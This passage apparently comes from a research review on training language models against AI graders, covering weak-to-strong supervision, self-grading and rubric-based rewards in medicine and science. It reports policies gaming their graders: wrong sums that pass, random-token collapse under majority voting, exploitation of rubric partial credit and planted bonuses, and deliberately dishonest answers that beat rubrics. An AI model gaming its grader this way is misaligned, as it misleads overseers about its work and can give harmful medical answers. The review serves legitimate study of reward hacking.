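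Most of the wrong answers that passed looked like ordinary solutions, without invented policies or strange strings of text. In one, the larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31. The 7-billion-parameter grader accepted it. Graders that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training generally accepted fewer such mistakes by the end, but none stopped the policy from finding more mistakes that would pass.

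## Training runs that vary the grader's strength relative to the model

Most of the experiments with a hidden reference grader used labels from a model much larger than the policy. Other researchers have tested whether the grader has to be better than the policy by varying the grader's strength, in some cases using a grader weaker than the policy or having the model grade its own outputs.

### A grader no larger than the policy

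In an early test at Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained the smallest PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*). The largest PaLM 2 model compared pairs of summaries in one run, and a model the same size as the policy did so in another. In each run, they trained a reward model on the comparisons and then trained the policy against it. People then compared the trained policy's summaries with those of the starting model, which had only learned by imitation.

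They preferred the trained policy 71% of the time when the large model had done the labelling and 68% when the small one had, a difference that could be due to chance. When the comparisons came from humans instead, the figure was 73%.

On pairs where human raters had a clear preference, the large labeller agreed with them 78% of the time and the small one 63%. This 15-point gap in label quality led to a gap of only about 3 points in the result, which makes sense if many of the small labeller's errors were random and averaged out. Small labellers also tended to favour a summary because of its position, and the team cancelled part of that bias by asking about every pair in both orders. The reward model was the same small size in both runs, which may have kept the policy from benefiting fully from the larger labeller.

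Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model and had the small labeller score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the grader was the same model as the starting policy, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer answers, but people still preferred them after a correction for length. But the starting models had never been trained with reinforcement learning, so they probably had a lot of easy improvement left.

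### Strong models trained on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the supervisor is far weaker than the model it trains. The OpenAI team wanted a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. For each task, they did the following:

1. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples.
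2. They trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained the same large model on true labels, to find the best it could do.

The measure they introduced is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong model with true labels − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on true labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. The PGR is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it does as well as the model trained on true labels.

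The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the supervisor was slightly weaker, but almost nothing when it was very weak.

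The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is the job of a reward model. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This result is the closest to the bottleneck claim because it concerns judging work that has no answer key. It shows how well a weak grader can teach a stronger grader, but Burns and colleagues never trained a policy against the resulting reward models, so it doesn't show what a policy would have learned from them.

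Students also picked up their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training examples. This looks like over-optimisation, though it happened without any reinforcement learning. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR in reward modelling, but finding that moment requires true labels.

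The team had more success with a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using a chain of models, each a little stronger than the one that taught it, helped on chess and helped slightly on language tasks, but did not help with reward modelling.

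*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that, on tasks where the model predicts a number, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least as much as the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.25 and the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels by 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.15. In the theorem, disagreement helps because the student fits the labels as closely as its existing knowledge allows and what it cannot fit is mostly error, so random disagreement would not help. Burns and colleagues saw a matching pattern, in which larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

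They also warn that their set-up may make the problem look too easy. The students were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, including examples of these tasks done well, so a hint from a weak supervisor may have been enough. Pretraining also gave them little reason to learn what mistakes a much smaller model makes, whereas future models will be very good at predicting human mistakes and could learn to reproduce what a rater would say.

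Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) later found, in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, that the gains in reward modelling are also fragile. They had models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters supervise reward models with 8 billion, then tested these students on preferences from other datasets of the same broad kind. One student beat its supervisor by 1.5 points on the dataset it had trained on and by 0.5 points on another. Keeping the student's internal representations close to those it had before training often helped, and in one case raised the gain on a new dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. But another student trained this way still scored 2.6 points below its weak supervisor on a new dataset.

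One of their results was a PGR of 1,537%. PGR gets this large when the large model barely outperforms the small one even with true labels, because the formula divides by the small gap between them. On preference data of this kind, the plain difference in accuracy is more informative.

### Training the grader as well

The best evidence that a stronger grader helps comes from *RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues at Meta. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a simple program cannot check, for example because they are complicated expressions. The graders reasoned before giving a verdict and had no answer key. The team then tested the trained model on five mathematics competitions whose answers a program can check.

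The team used some graders with only a prompt and trained others. To train a grader, they collected the policy's own answers, used gpt-oss-120b to mark each one right or wrong, and rewarded the grader for matching those marks. The table gives each grader's accuracy on a separate set of the policy's answers, where the team reported it.

| Grader | Grader's accuracy | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|
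| None (policy before training) | – | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 56.6% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 56.9% | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 70.3% | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 81.1% | 43.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | – | 41.3 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter grader was the same model as the policy and graded little better than chance, but the policy still gained 3.6 points from it. Training this grader on almost 19,000 verdicts from a far stronger model added nothing. It probably lacked the ability to follow the mathematics, since it had plenty of good examples to learn from. The same training made the 32-billion-parameter grader 11 points more accurate, and its policy scored 1.5 points higher.

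Each competition has only about 30 problems, so differences of a point or two could be noise. The ranking was also less clear-cut on a separate physics test, where the policy that graded itself scored 17.8 and the one with the prompted 32-billion-parameter grader scored 16.5. The policy with the trained grader still did best, at 18.8.

The results also depended on which model's answers the grader was trained on. The team trained two more 32-billion-parameter graders in the same way, one on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and one on answers from Qwen3-8B. Each became better at grading the model whose answers it was trained on. The policies trained against them scored 41.1 and 40.4, well above the starting point but slightly below the 41.9 reached when the same grader was only prompted. Training the grader on other models' answers therefore did not improve on prompting, whether those answers were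 easier to grade than the policy's own (Llama-3.1-8B) or harder (Qwen3-8B).

A grader trained on the policy's early answers can go out of date in the same way, because the policy keeps changing. Lee and colleagues suggest this as one reason their policy did better when trained on direct scores than when trained with a reward model, which had learned only from answers written before the policy's training began. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred summaries from the policy trained on direct scores 60% of the time.

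A strong grader could do better than an answer key. On a set of easier problems, the policy reached 39.6 when a program graded it by comparing final answers with the key, and 41.2 when the trained 32-billion-parameter grader graded it without the key. Whitehouse and colleagues point out that the grader can also find errors in the working, which the program ignores.

For ordinary user requests, which have no answer key, the team tried only the policy's own model as the grader, comparing answers in pairs. The policy's score on creative-writing prompts rose from 6.9% to 14.7%, about as high as with one specialised reward model of 8 billion parameters and well above the score with another. However, GPT-4.1 judged these answers, and a policy in Liu and colleagues' experiments had learned to fool it. The team also did not test whether a larger grader would have done better on these requests.

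### The gap or the grader itself

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that a large gap in ability between grader and policy is essential. But in the comparisons above they kept the policy the same, so a wider gap always also meant a better grader. Wang varied both the grader and the policy, which allows a comparison between a good grader with a small lead and a worse one with a large lead.

In one comparison, a 3-billion-parameter grader marked a policy about a sixth of its size. After 26 steps of training, the grader accepted half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. A 7-billion-parameter grader took about 90 steps to reach the same point, even though its policy was relatively larger, at a fifth of its size, and its lead in skill was smaller. Across all 12 pairings, how often the grader accepted wrong answers late in training had a correlation of −0.69 with its initial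 accuracy and −0.30 with the gap between grader and policy. Twelve pairings are too few to rule out that the gap matters just as much as initial accuracy.

One of Wang's graders was less than half the size of its policy and solved slightly fewer of the problems. With this grader, the policy's accuracy fell from 61% to 47%, and the grader ended up accepting almost every wrong answer. With a grader the same size as the policy, accuracy fell to 43%. The two graders came from different model families, so the comparison is rough.

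In other studies, policies have surpassed their graders. The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) could correctly answer about 66% of the training questions itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. It learned by debating in front of the judge, and the arguments may have helped the judge grade answers that it could not have produced.

Grading is also easier for a small model when it has a rubric. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter policy scored higher on science questions when its grader was a specially trained 1.7-billion-parameter model than when it was an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. In *QUBRIC* (2026), policies trained with the same rubrics were of similar quality whether the grader had 32 billion parameters, had 235 billion,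 or was a leading commercial model. Much of the judgement in such systems goes into writing the rubric, so a small grader's success doesn't mean that it could identify what a good answer contains without one.

### Models that grade themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both policy and grader, so that the grader might improve along with the policy. Later studies have compared this kind of training with training on true labels, and have continued it long enough for it to fail.

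In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model grade its own answers by majority vote. The model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and each answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. On two of three sets of training problems, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and at its peak this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competitions it had not trained on.

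On the third and hardest set, the model at first kept pace with one trained on true labels. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what the model trained on true labels eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model had started to write strings of random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. It earned the full reward because all its answers then agreed. The same thing happened on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the problems.

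Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. Correct answers to 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop training. When they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, chosen by how often the model's answers agreed, accuracy kept rising for three passes and came close to that of training on the full set with true labels. Training was also stable when they took the majority answers once from the original model and never updated them, and this worked about as well as updating them throughout. Under the solver–verifier equations, a model can improve further if its verifier improves during training, but here the improved model's votes were apparently no more useful than the original's.

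Voting only works when answers are short enough to match. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, had models judge their own solutions, which is closer than voting to how an LLM judge would grade an essay. Their main test was a logic puzzle about a group of people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. The model has to work out from their statements which people are liars. It trained on puzzles with two or three people and was tested on puzzles with up to eight.

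The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. The team discarded solutions on which its verdicts were split, then trained it to prefer accepted solutions over rejected ones. In a second version, the model also revised rejected solutions until it accepted them. The table shows the results of one round, using the better version for each model. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the gain from self-grading as a share of the gain from true labels.

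| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | True labels | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

Qi and colleagues describe a capability threshold, which they put at a starting accuracy of about 30% for this puzzle. Below it, the model's verdicts are too noisy to learn much from, and the smallest model often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised them. The Qwen model fits this account, since it is larger than Gemma 3 4B but worse at the puzzle, and it gained much less. Four models and one puzzle are weak evidence for an exact threshold. Gemma 3 4B also improved even though its verdicts were poor. In a sample of 100 solutions, it accepted 26 of the 50 correct ones and 21 of the 50 wrong ones.

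The gains shrank quickly. Over three rounds without revision, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3% and at best 44.1%. When the team used true labels for the second or third round instead, accuracy rose to about 53%. The model could still have learned a good deal from these puzzles, but in this case the grader limited it, because its own verdicts were no longer accurate enough to learn much from.

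The results were weaker on a broader set of 20,000 prompts that included proofs and science questions without checkable answers. After training on its own verdicts, Gemma 3 4B gained 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test and 2.9 points on word problems with tables, but did not improve on school mathematics. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell plausible arguments from sound ones, but they could not confirm this without an answer key.

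### What a peer can add

Most of these gains seem to come from ability that the policy already had. In the puzzle experiments, self-grading made a single answer more likely to be right, but barely changed the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right. Wang found a similar pattern after 50 training steps with a 3-billion-parameter grader. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when its answers were drawn at random. The accuracy of its most likely answer rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the noise, so the policy had mostly learned to give the answer that was already most likely more often.

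Wang saw the same early pattern when the reward came from the answer key, and the *DeepSeekMath* experiments had a similar result, so the pattern is not limited to weak graders. But a good grader leads to larger gains. On puzzles with six to eight people, Gemma 3 4B started at 10%. It reached about 21% when trained on its own verdicts, and 30% when a round of that training was followed by one on true labels.

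Models have repeatedly improved with a peer, a weaker model or themselves as the grader, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a grader must be better than the policy. These findings fit the weaker claim that a policy stops improving when its grader can no longer pick out its better answers. How soon that happens depends on how much unused ability the policy has. The dialogue model that Google trained on its own marks probably had a lot, because it had never been through reinforcement learning before. A model that has already had extensive post-training may have much less. The 10% recovered in reward modelling also suggests that weak labels are a poor way to bring out a strong model's sense of what people prefer.

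## Training on itemised criteria in medicine and science

A model that judges whole answers badly may still tell correctly whether an answer mentions a particular fact. Rubrics use this ability by splitting one hard judgement into many small ones. Whoever writes the rubric, rather than the grader, may then limit what the trained model can learn. Several teams have tested this on medical and scientific questions.

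### From yes-or-no verdicts to a reward

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. Fever at that age can mean a serious infection, so a doctor needs to see the baby urgently. Answer A tells the parent to go to hospital now and says almost nothing else. Answer B is a long guide to looking after a feverish baby at home. The table shows a rubric with five criteria and the grader's verdicts on each.

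| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have the baby seen urgently | 8 | Yes | No |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | 4 | No | Yes |
| Advises the parent to keep offering feeds | 3 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to take a baby's temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −3 | No | No |

A negative weight marks something to avoid, and an answer earns those points by leaving it out. The reward is

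(weight of the good things included + weight of the bad things avoided) / total weight

The weights add up to 20 if we ignore the minus sign. Answer A scores (8 + 3)/20 = 0.55, and answer B scores (4 + 3 + 2 + 3)/20 = 0.60. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, training would make B more likely and A less likely. The grader's verdicts are all correct, but B scores higher because its three minor points together outweigh the important one it missed.

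### Rubrics written from reference answers

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. For each question, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

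Gunjal and colleagues, who presented their work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tried two ways of using the rubric. In one, the grader checked each criterion and a formula added up the weights. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. They also compared their models with models trained on overall marks given without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

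Some of the 31% comes from the reference answers, which the grader without a rubric did not have. A smaller experiment helps to separate the two effects. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the grader had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
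| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. The model's rubrics did about as well as the physicians', provided the model had a good answer to work from. Using the same general criteria for every question did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

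Rubrics also helped small graders most. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made a worse copy of each, and had models of different sizes score both versions. Every model picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smaller models closed much of their gap with the larger ones. This is evidence against the idea that a grader's unaided ability to judge quality limits what a policy can learn from that grader.

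The HealthBench gain needs checking because GPT-4o-mini scored both the training and test answers. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored well on both. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond does not have this problem, since that test has an answer key.

### When the grader misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this kind of exploitation. They separated two problems that look alike: a grader may misapply the rubric, or it may correctly apply a rubric that omits something important.

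Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large model-generated collection. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The reference grader was a panel of three leading models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields.

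Every 25 training steps, the team picked out the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit and checked them with the panel:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If a policy gains credit for 100 points' worth of criteria and the whole panel rejects 40 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

| Field | GPT-4o-mini as grader | gpt-oss-120b as grader |
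|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the new credit from the weak grader was therefore false. The medical policy trained with it still improved at first. Its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the same policy rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then fell to 0.28, while the policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.32 and stayed there.

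Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again rose by about 25 points, but the panel scored the larger policies higher than the small one. The grader therefore did not limit all three policies to the same score, although they exploited it at a similar rate.

The team then classified 53,447 of the false credits, using one model to describe each mistake and another to sort the descriptions. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, which the fever question can illustrate:

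- *Partial credit* (36%): the criterion requires several things and the grader accepts some of them. An answer has to send the baby to hospital and explain why, and it gets the credit without explaining.
- *Reading between the lines* (35%): the grader credits something that the answer never states. An answer gets credit for warning against ibuprofen because it doesn't recommend any.
- *Loose matching* (29%): the grader accepts a related claim in place of the required one. A remark that fevers can be serious passes for the advice that this baby needs urgent care.

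Partial credit was the largest group of mistakes, even though every grader was instructed to give credit only when all parts of a criterion were met. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training, so the errors look systematic.

Comparing two graders cannot prove that a particular flaw causes the damage, because the graders differ in many ways. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore deliberately introduced flaws into a rubric grader. They added a bonus of 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. They used the score without the bonus to measure quality.

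Qwen3-4B, trained on HealthBench questions, learned to exploit three of the four planted flaws, all except a preference for a particular format. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 460, depending on the run, and tended to begin sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. Training without a planted flaw raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, and with the other two exploited flaws it ended at 43 to 44, so most of the improvement was lost.

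Developers can rarely afford to consult three leading models throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers would have been without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without seeing them. With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training grader's score kept rising.

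In the same experiment, the model scored 0.75 in medicine before any training when it could read the rubric. This was about twice the best score it achieved without the rubric after training with the weak grader. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, but it lacked the ability to choose which points belonged in the answer.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A better grader did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. With the rubric in front of them, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

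| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6%. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead, ramble or get something wrong.

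Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reproduce a medical rubric from the same collection that shows how this happens. The question is at what age children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation, which one sentence would answer. Some of the rubric's 16 criteria require a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two others give points for a short answer that keeps to the age range, but an answer can still score well without those points.

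Training on such rubrics changed the policy in the direction the weights rewarded. It met 42.5% of "include this" criteria after training, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of "avoid this" criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to any answer. Average length rose from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Meeting more "include this" criteria was almost unrelated to the proportion of claims that were false.

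The 78.4% figure probably overstates the harm. Judges without a rubric were told to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, and to tie the mark for correctness to the number of errors. This penalises long answers even when their error rate is the same. The result was also much closer on HealthBench questions, where the judges preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. A stronger training grader roughly halved the drop in overall quality in medicine and reduced it by more in science.

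The reversal has since appeared with different judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear. Rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's ordinary, question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on the physicians' shared criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

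Two judges from different developers, neither given a rubric, also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. But both judges chose the trained model almost every time in writing, and they disagreed in science, so training on rubrics does not always cause the reversal. The problem may be worse in medicine because one missing decision can make an otherwise thorough answer dangerous.

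*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to adding up points than to the choice of criteria. It proposes sorting the criteria into a few groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the fever example, one group could hold the urgent visit and the avoidance of ibuprofen, worth 11 points, and another could hold the advice on home care, worth 9. Answer A would then score 0.55 and answer B 0.45, which ranks them correctly. But if the warning signs went into the first group, A would score zero and B 0.25, so sorting the criteria also requires medical judgement.

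Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost score. The full method also names a failure that cancels each group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the grader mark the whole list at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single mark worked best. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference.

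More than half of the loss remained, so the adding-up is probably only part of the explanation, and omissions may account for some of the rest. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) offers some support for this by rewarding both coverage of the rubric and precision, which is broadly how little an answer contains beyond what is wanted. In comparisons without a rubric, policies trained for coverage alone beat the untrained model 10.6% of the time in medicine and 42.5% in science. Policies trained for both beat it 68.0% and 61.5% of the time.

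### Changing the rubric to make it harder to exploit

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria each time the grader scores a prompt. The grader uses the same remaining criteria for every answer in a GRPO group, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while a better answer usually scores well whichever criteria remain.

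The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference grader, on questions from outside the training set. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy when half the criteria were dropped:

| Field | Best reference score, without and with dropout | Average over steps 400–600, without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% → 31.5% | 28.2% → 30.1% |
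| Science | 67.5% → 69.8% | 50.4% → 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. A developer with a good reference grader could get nearly the same result by stopping early, so the method is most useful to those without one. Dropout also did not prevent most of the exploitation. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout.

The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. The largest was 3 points, for a policy with 4 billion parameters, which averaged 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without. A second run of the same dropout training averaged 23.1%. The gains in science were larger and appeared at all three model sizes, though each comes from a single run.

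Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, so dropping one copy changes little. The team therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. This raised the reference score by a further 1 to 3 points in all six reported comparisons. However, an earlier pair of runs for the medical 4-billion-parameter comparison gave the opposite result.

Developers can also repair a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which one model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. A second model confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, the rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location. The cycle runs up to seven times for each question.

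On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics ranked the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a model's first-draft rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. They contained hardly any more criteria than before. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the model described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers. In training, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a point or less. Those runs used general chat requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The experiments did not track a hidden grader's score during training, so they don't show whether the repairs prevent the late decline seen in medicine.

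A repaired rubric can still become outdated as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a model compare pairs of answers during training and turn the differences into new criteria. This added up to 8 percentage points over training on human-written rubrics alone, across GPQA, which has an answer key, and two chat benchmarks judged by a model. The new criteria can cover faults that nobody foresaw, but only if the model comparing the answers notices them.

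### Rubrics under deliberate attack

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated rubrics reward honesty when the honest answer is that the question can't be settled. Each of its 169 tasks has a few documents and a question that they cannot settle. A model wrote a rubric for each task, and Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible. The rubric failed if that answer violated the written honesty conditions but scored at least as well as an honest answer.

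One task required a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on treating hospital patients. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if the absence of trials proved that the drug has no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while an honest answer scored 36. A stronger grader would not have helped, because the grader had applied the rubric faithfully.

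On the 150 tasks that all eleven rubric-writing models attempted, the failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 of the hardest tasks, an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered Opus 5's failure rate from 36% to 22% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%. Seven of the eleven models did no better on these tasks than a crude rubric that rewarded decisive answers. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claims to make. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, though, since the team chose these tasks partly because they defeated generated rubrics.

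The rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for dishonesty. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the failure rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 checked them, 67% with a Gemini model and 76% with a GPT-5.6 model.

The rubrics did much better without an attacker. In this test, an ordinary model wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks without seeing the rubric. At least one answer was honest on 13 of the tasks, and an honest answer got the top score on all 13. Training falls somewhere between the tests with and without an attacker, because a policy does not set out to deceive but makes far more than five attempts at finding what scores well.

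### How far human experts have checked the results

Mahmoud and colleagues checked some of the verdicts behind these findings by comparing their graders with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to passes and fails and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel's three models scored between 79 and 81, similar to the agreement among experts in related studies. GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76.

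The stronger training grader, gpt-oss-120b, scored 80, so it matched the experts as well as the panel did. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the grader's new credits, but some of those rejections may therefore be the panel's mistakes. The experts had also marked answers from GPT-4, which are very different from those a policy writes late in training.

No expert compared the trained and untrained models' answers, so the evidence for the reversal in medicine comes from grading by other models. Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, but models applied them. *Rubric Dropout* and *Rubric Armor* used models to judge their trained policies. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, one of the researchers rated 40 answers without seeing the grading model's verdicts, and the ratings matched the verdicts on 38.

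A direct check would not need many physicians. If they preferred the untrained model on 78% of questions, as the panel did, 50 blind comparisons would have about a 99% chance of ruling out an even split at the usual 5% significance level.

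## Training runs built on small amounts of expert input

Fifty blind comparisons may be enough to test a trained model, but training one takes far more grades than a panel of experts can give. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model to write short stories. Training directly on an expert's grades took on the order of 100,000 stories. Grading that many at ten minutes each would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

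Hiring more people gets the grading done sooner, but it is still expensive. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) paid professional writers $100 to rank ten sets of three paragraphs in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. At that rate, 100,000 paragraphs would cost about $330,000, and whole stories would cost more because they take longer to read. The grades would also have to arrive quickly, because each update to the policy requires grades for its latest stories. Each update in Ye and Benton's story runs used 64 stories, which would take one person more than ten hours to read.

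Developers therefore use experts to build or correct a grader, which then marks everything else. Experts can give their judgement as comments, finished writing, edits, criteria or plain labels, and the form affects how much the grader learns.

### Comments collected during training

Ye and Benton used Claude Opus 4.1 as a stand-in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of a story and then gave a mark out of 100. Qwen3-8B, a much weaker model, served as both the policy and the training grader. Training went in rounds:

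1. The grader learns from the expert's critiques of the policy's current stories.
2. The policy trains against the grader.
3. Training pauses when the expert's marks on a small sample begin to fall or, with the more robust graders, after a fixed number of steps.
4. The expert critiques a fresh batch of stories, and the next round begins.

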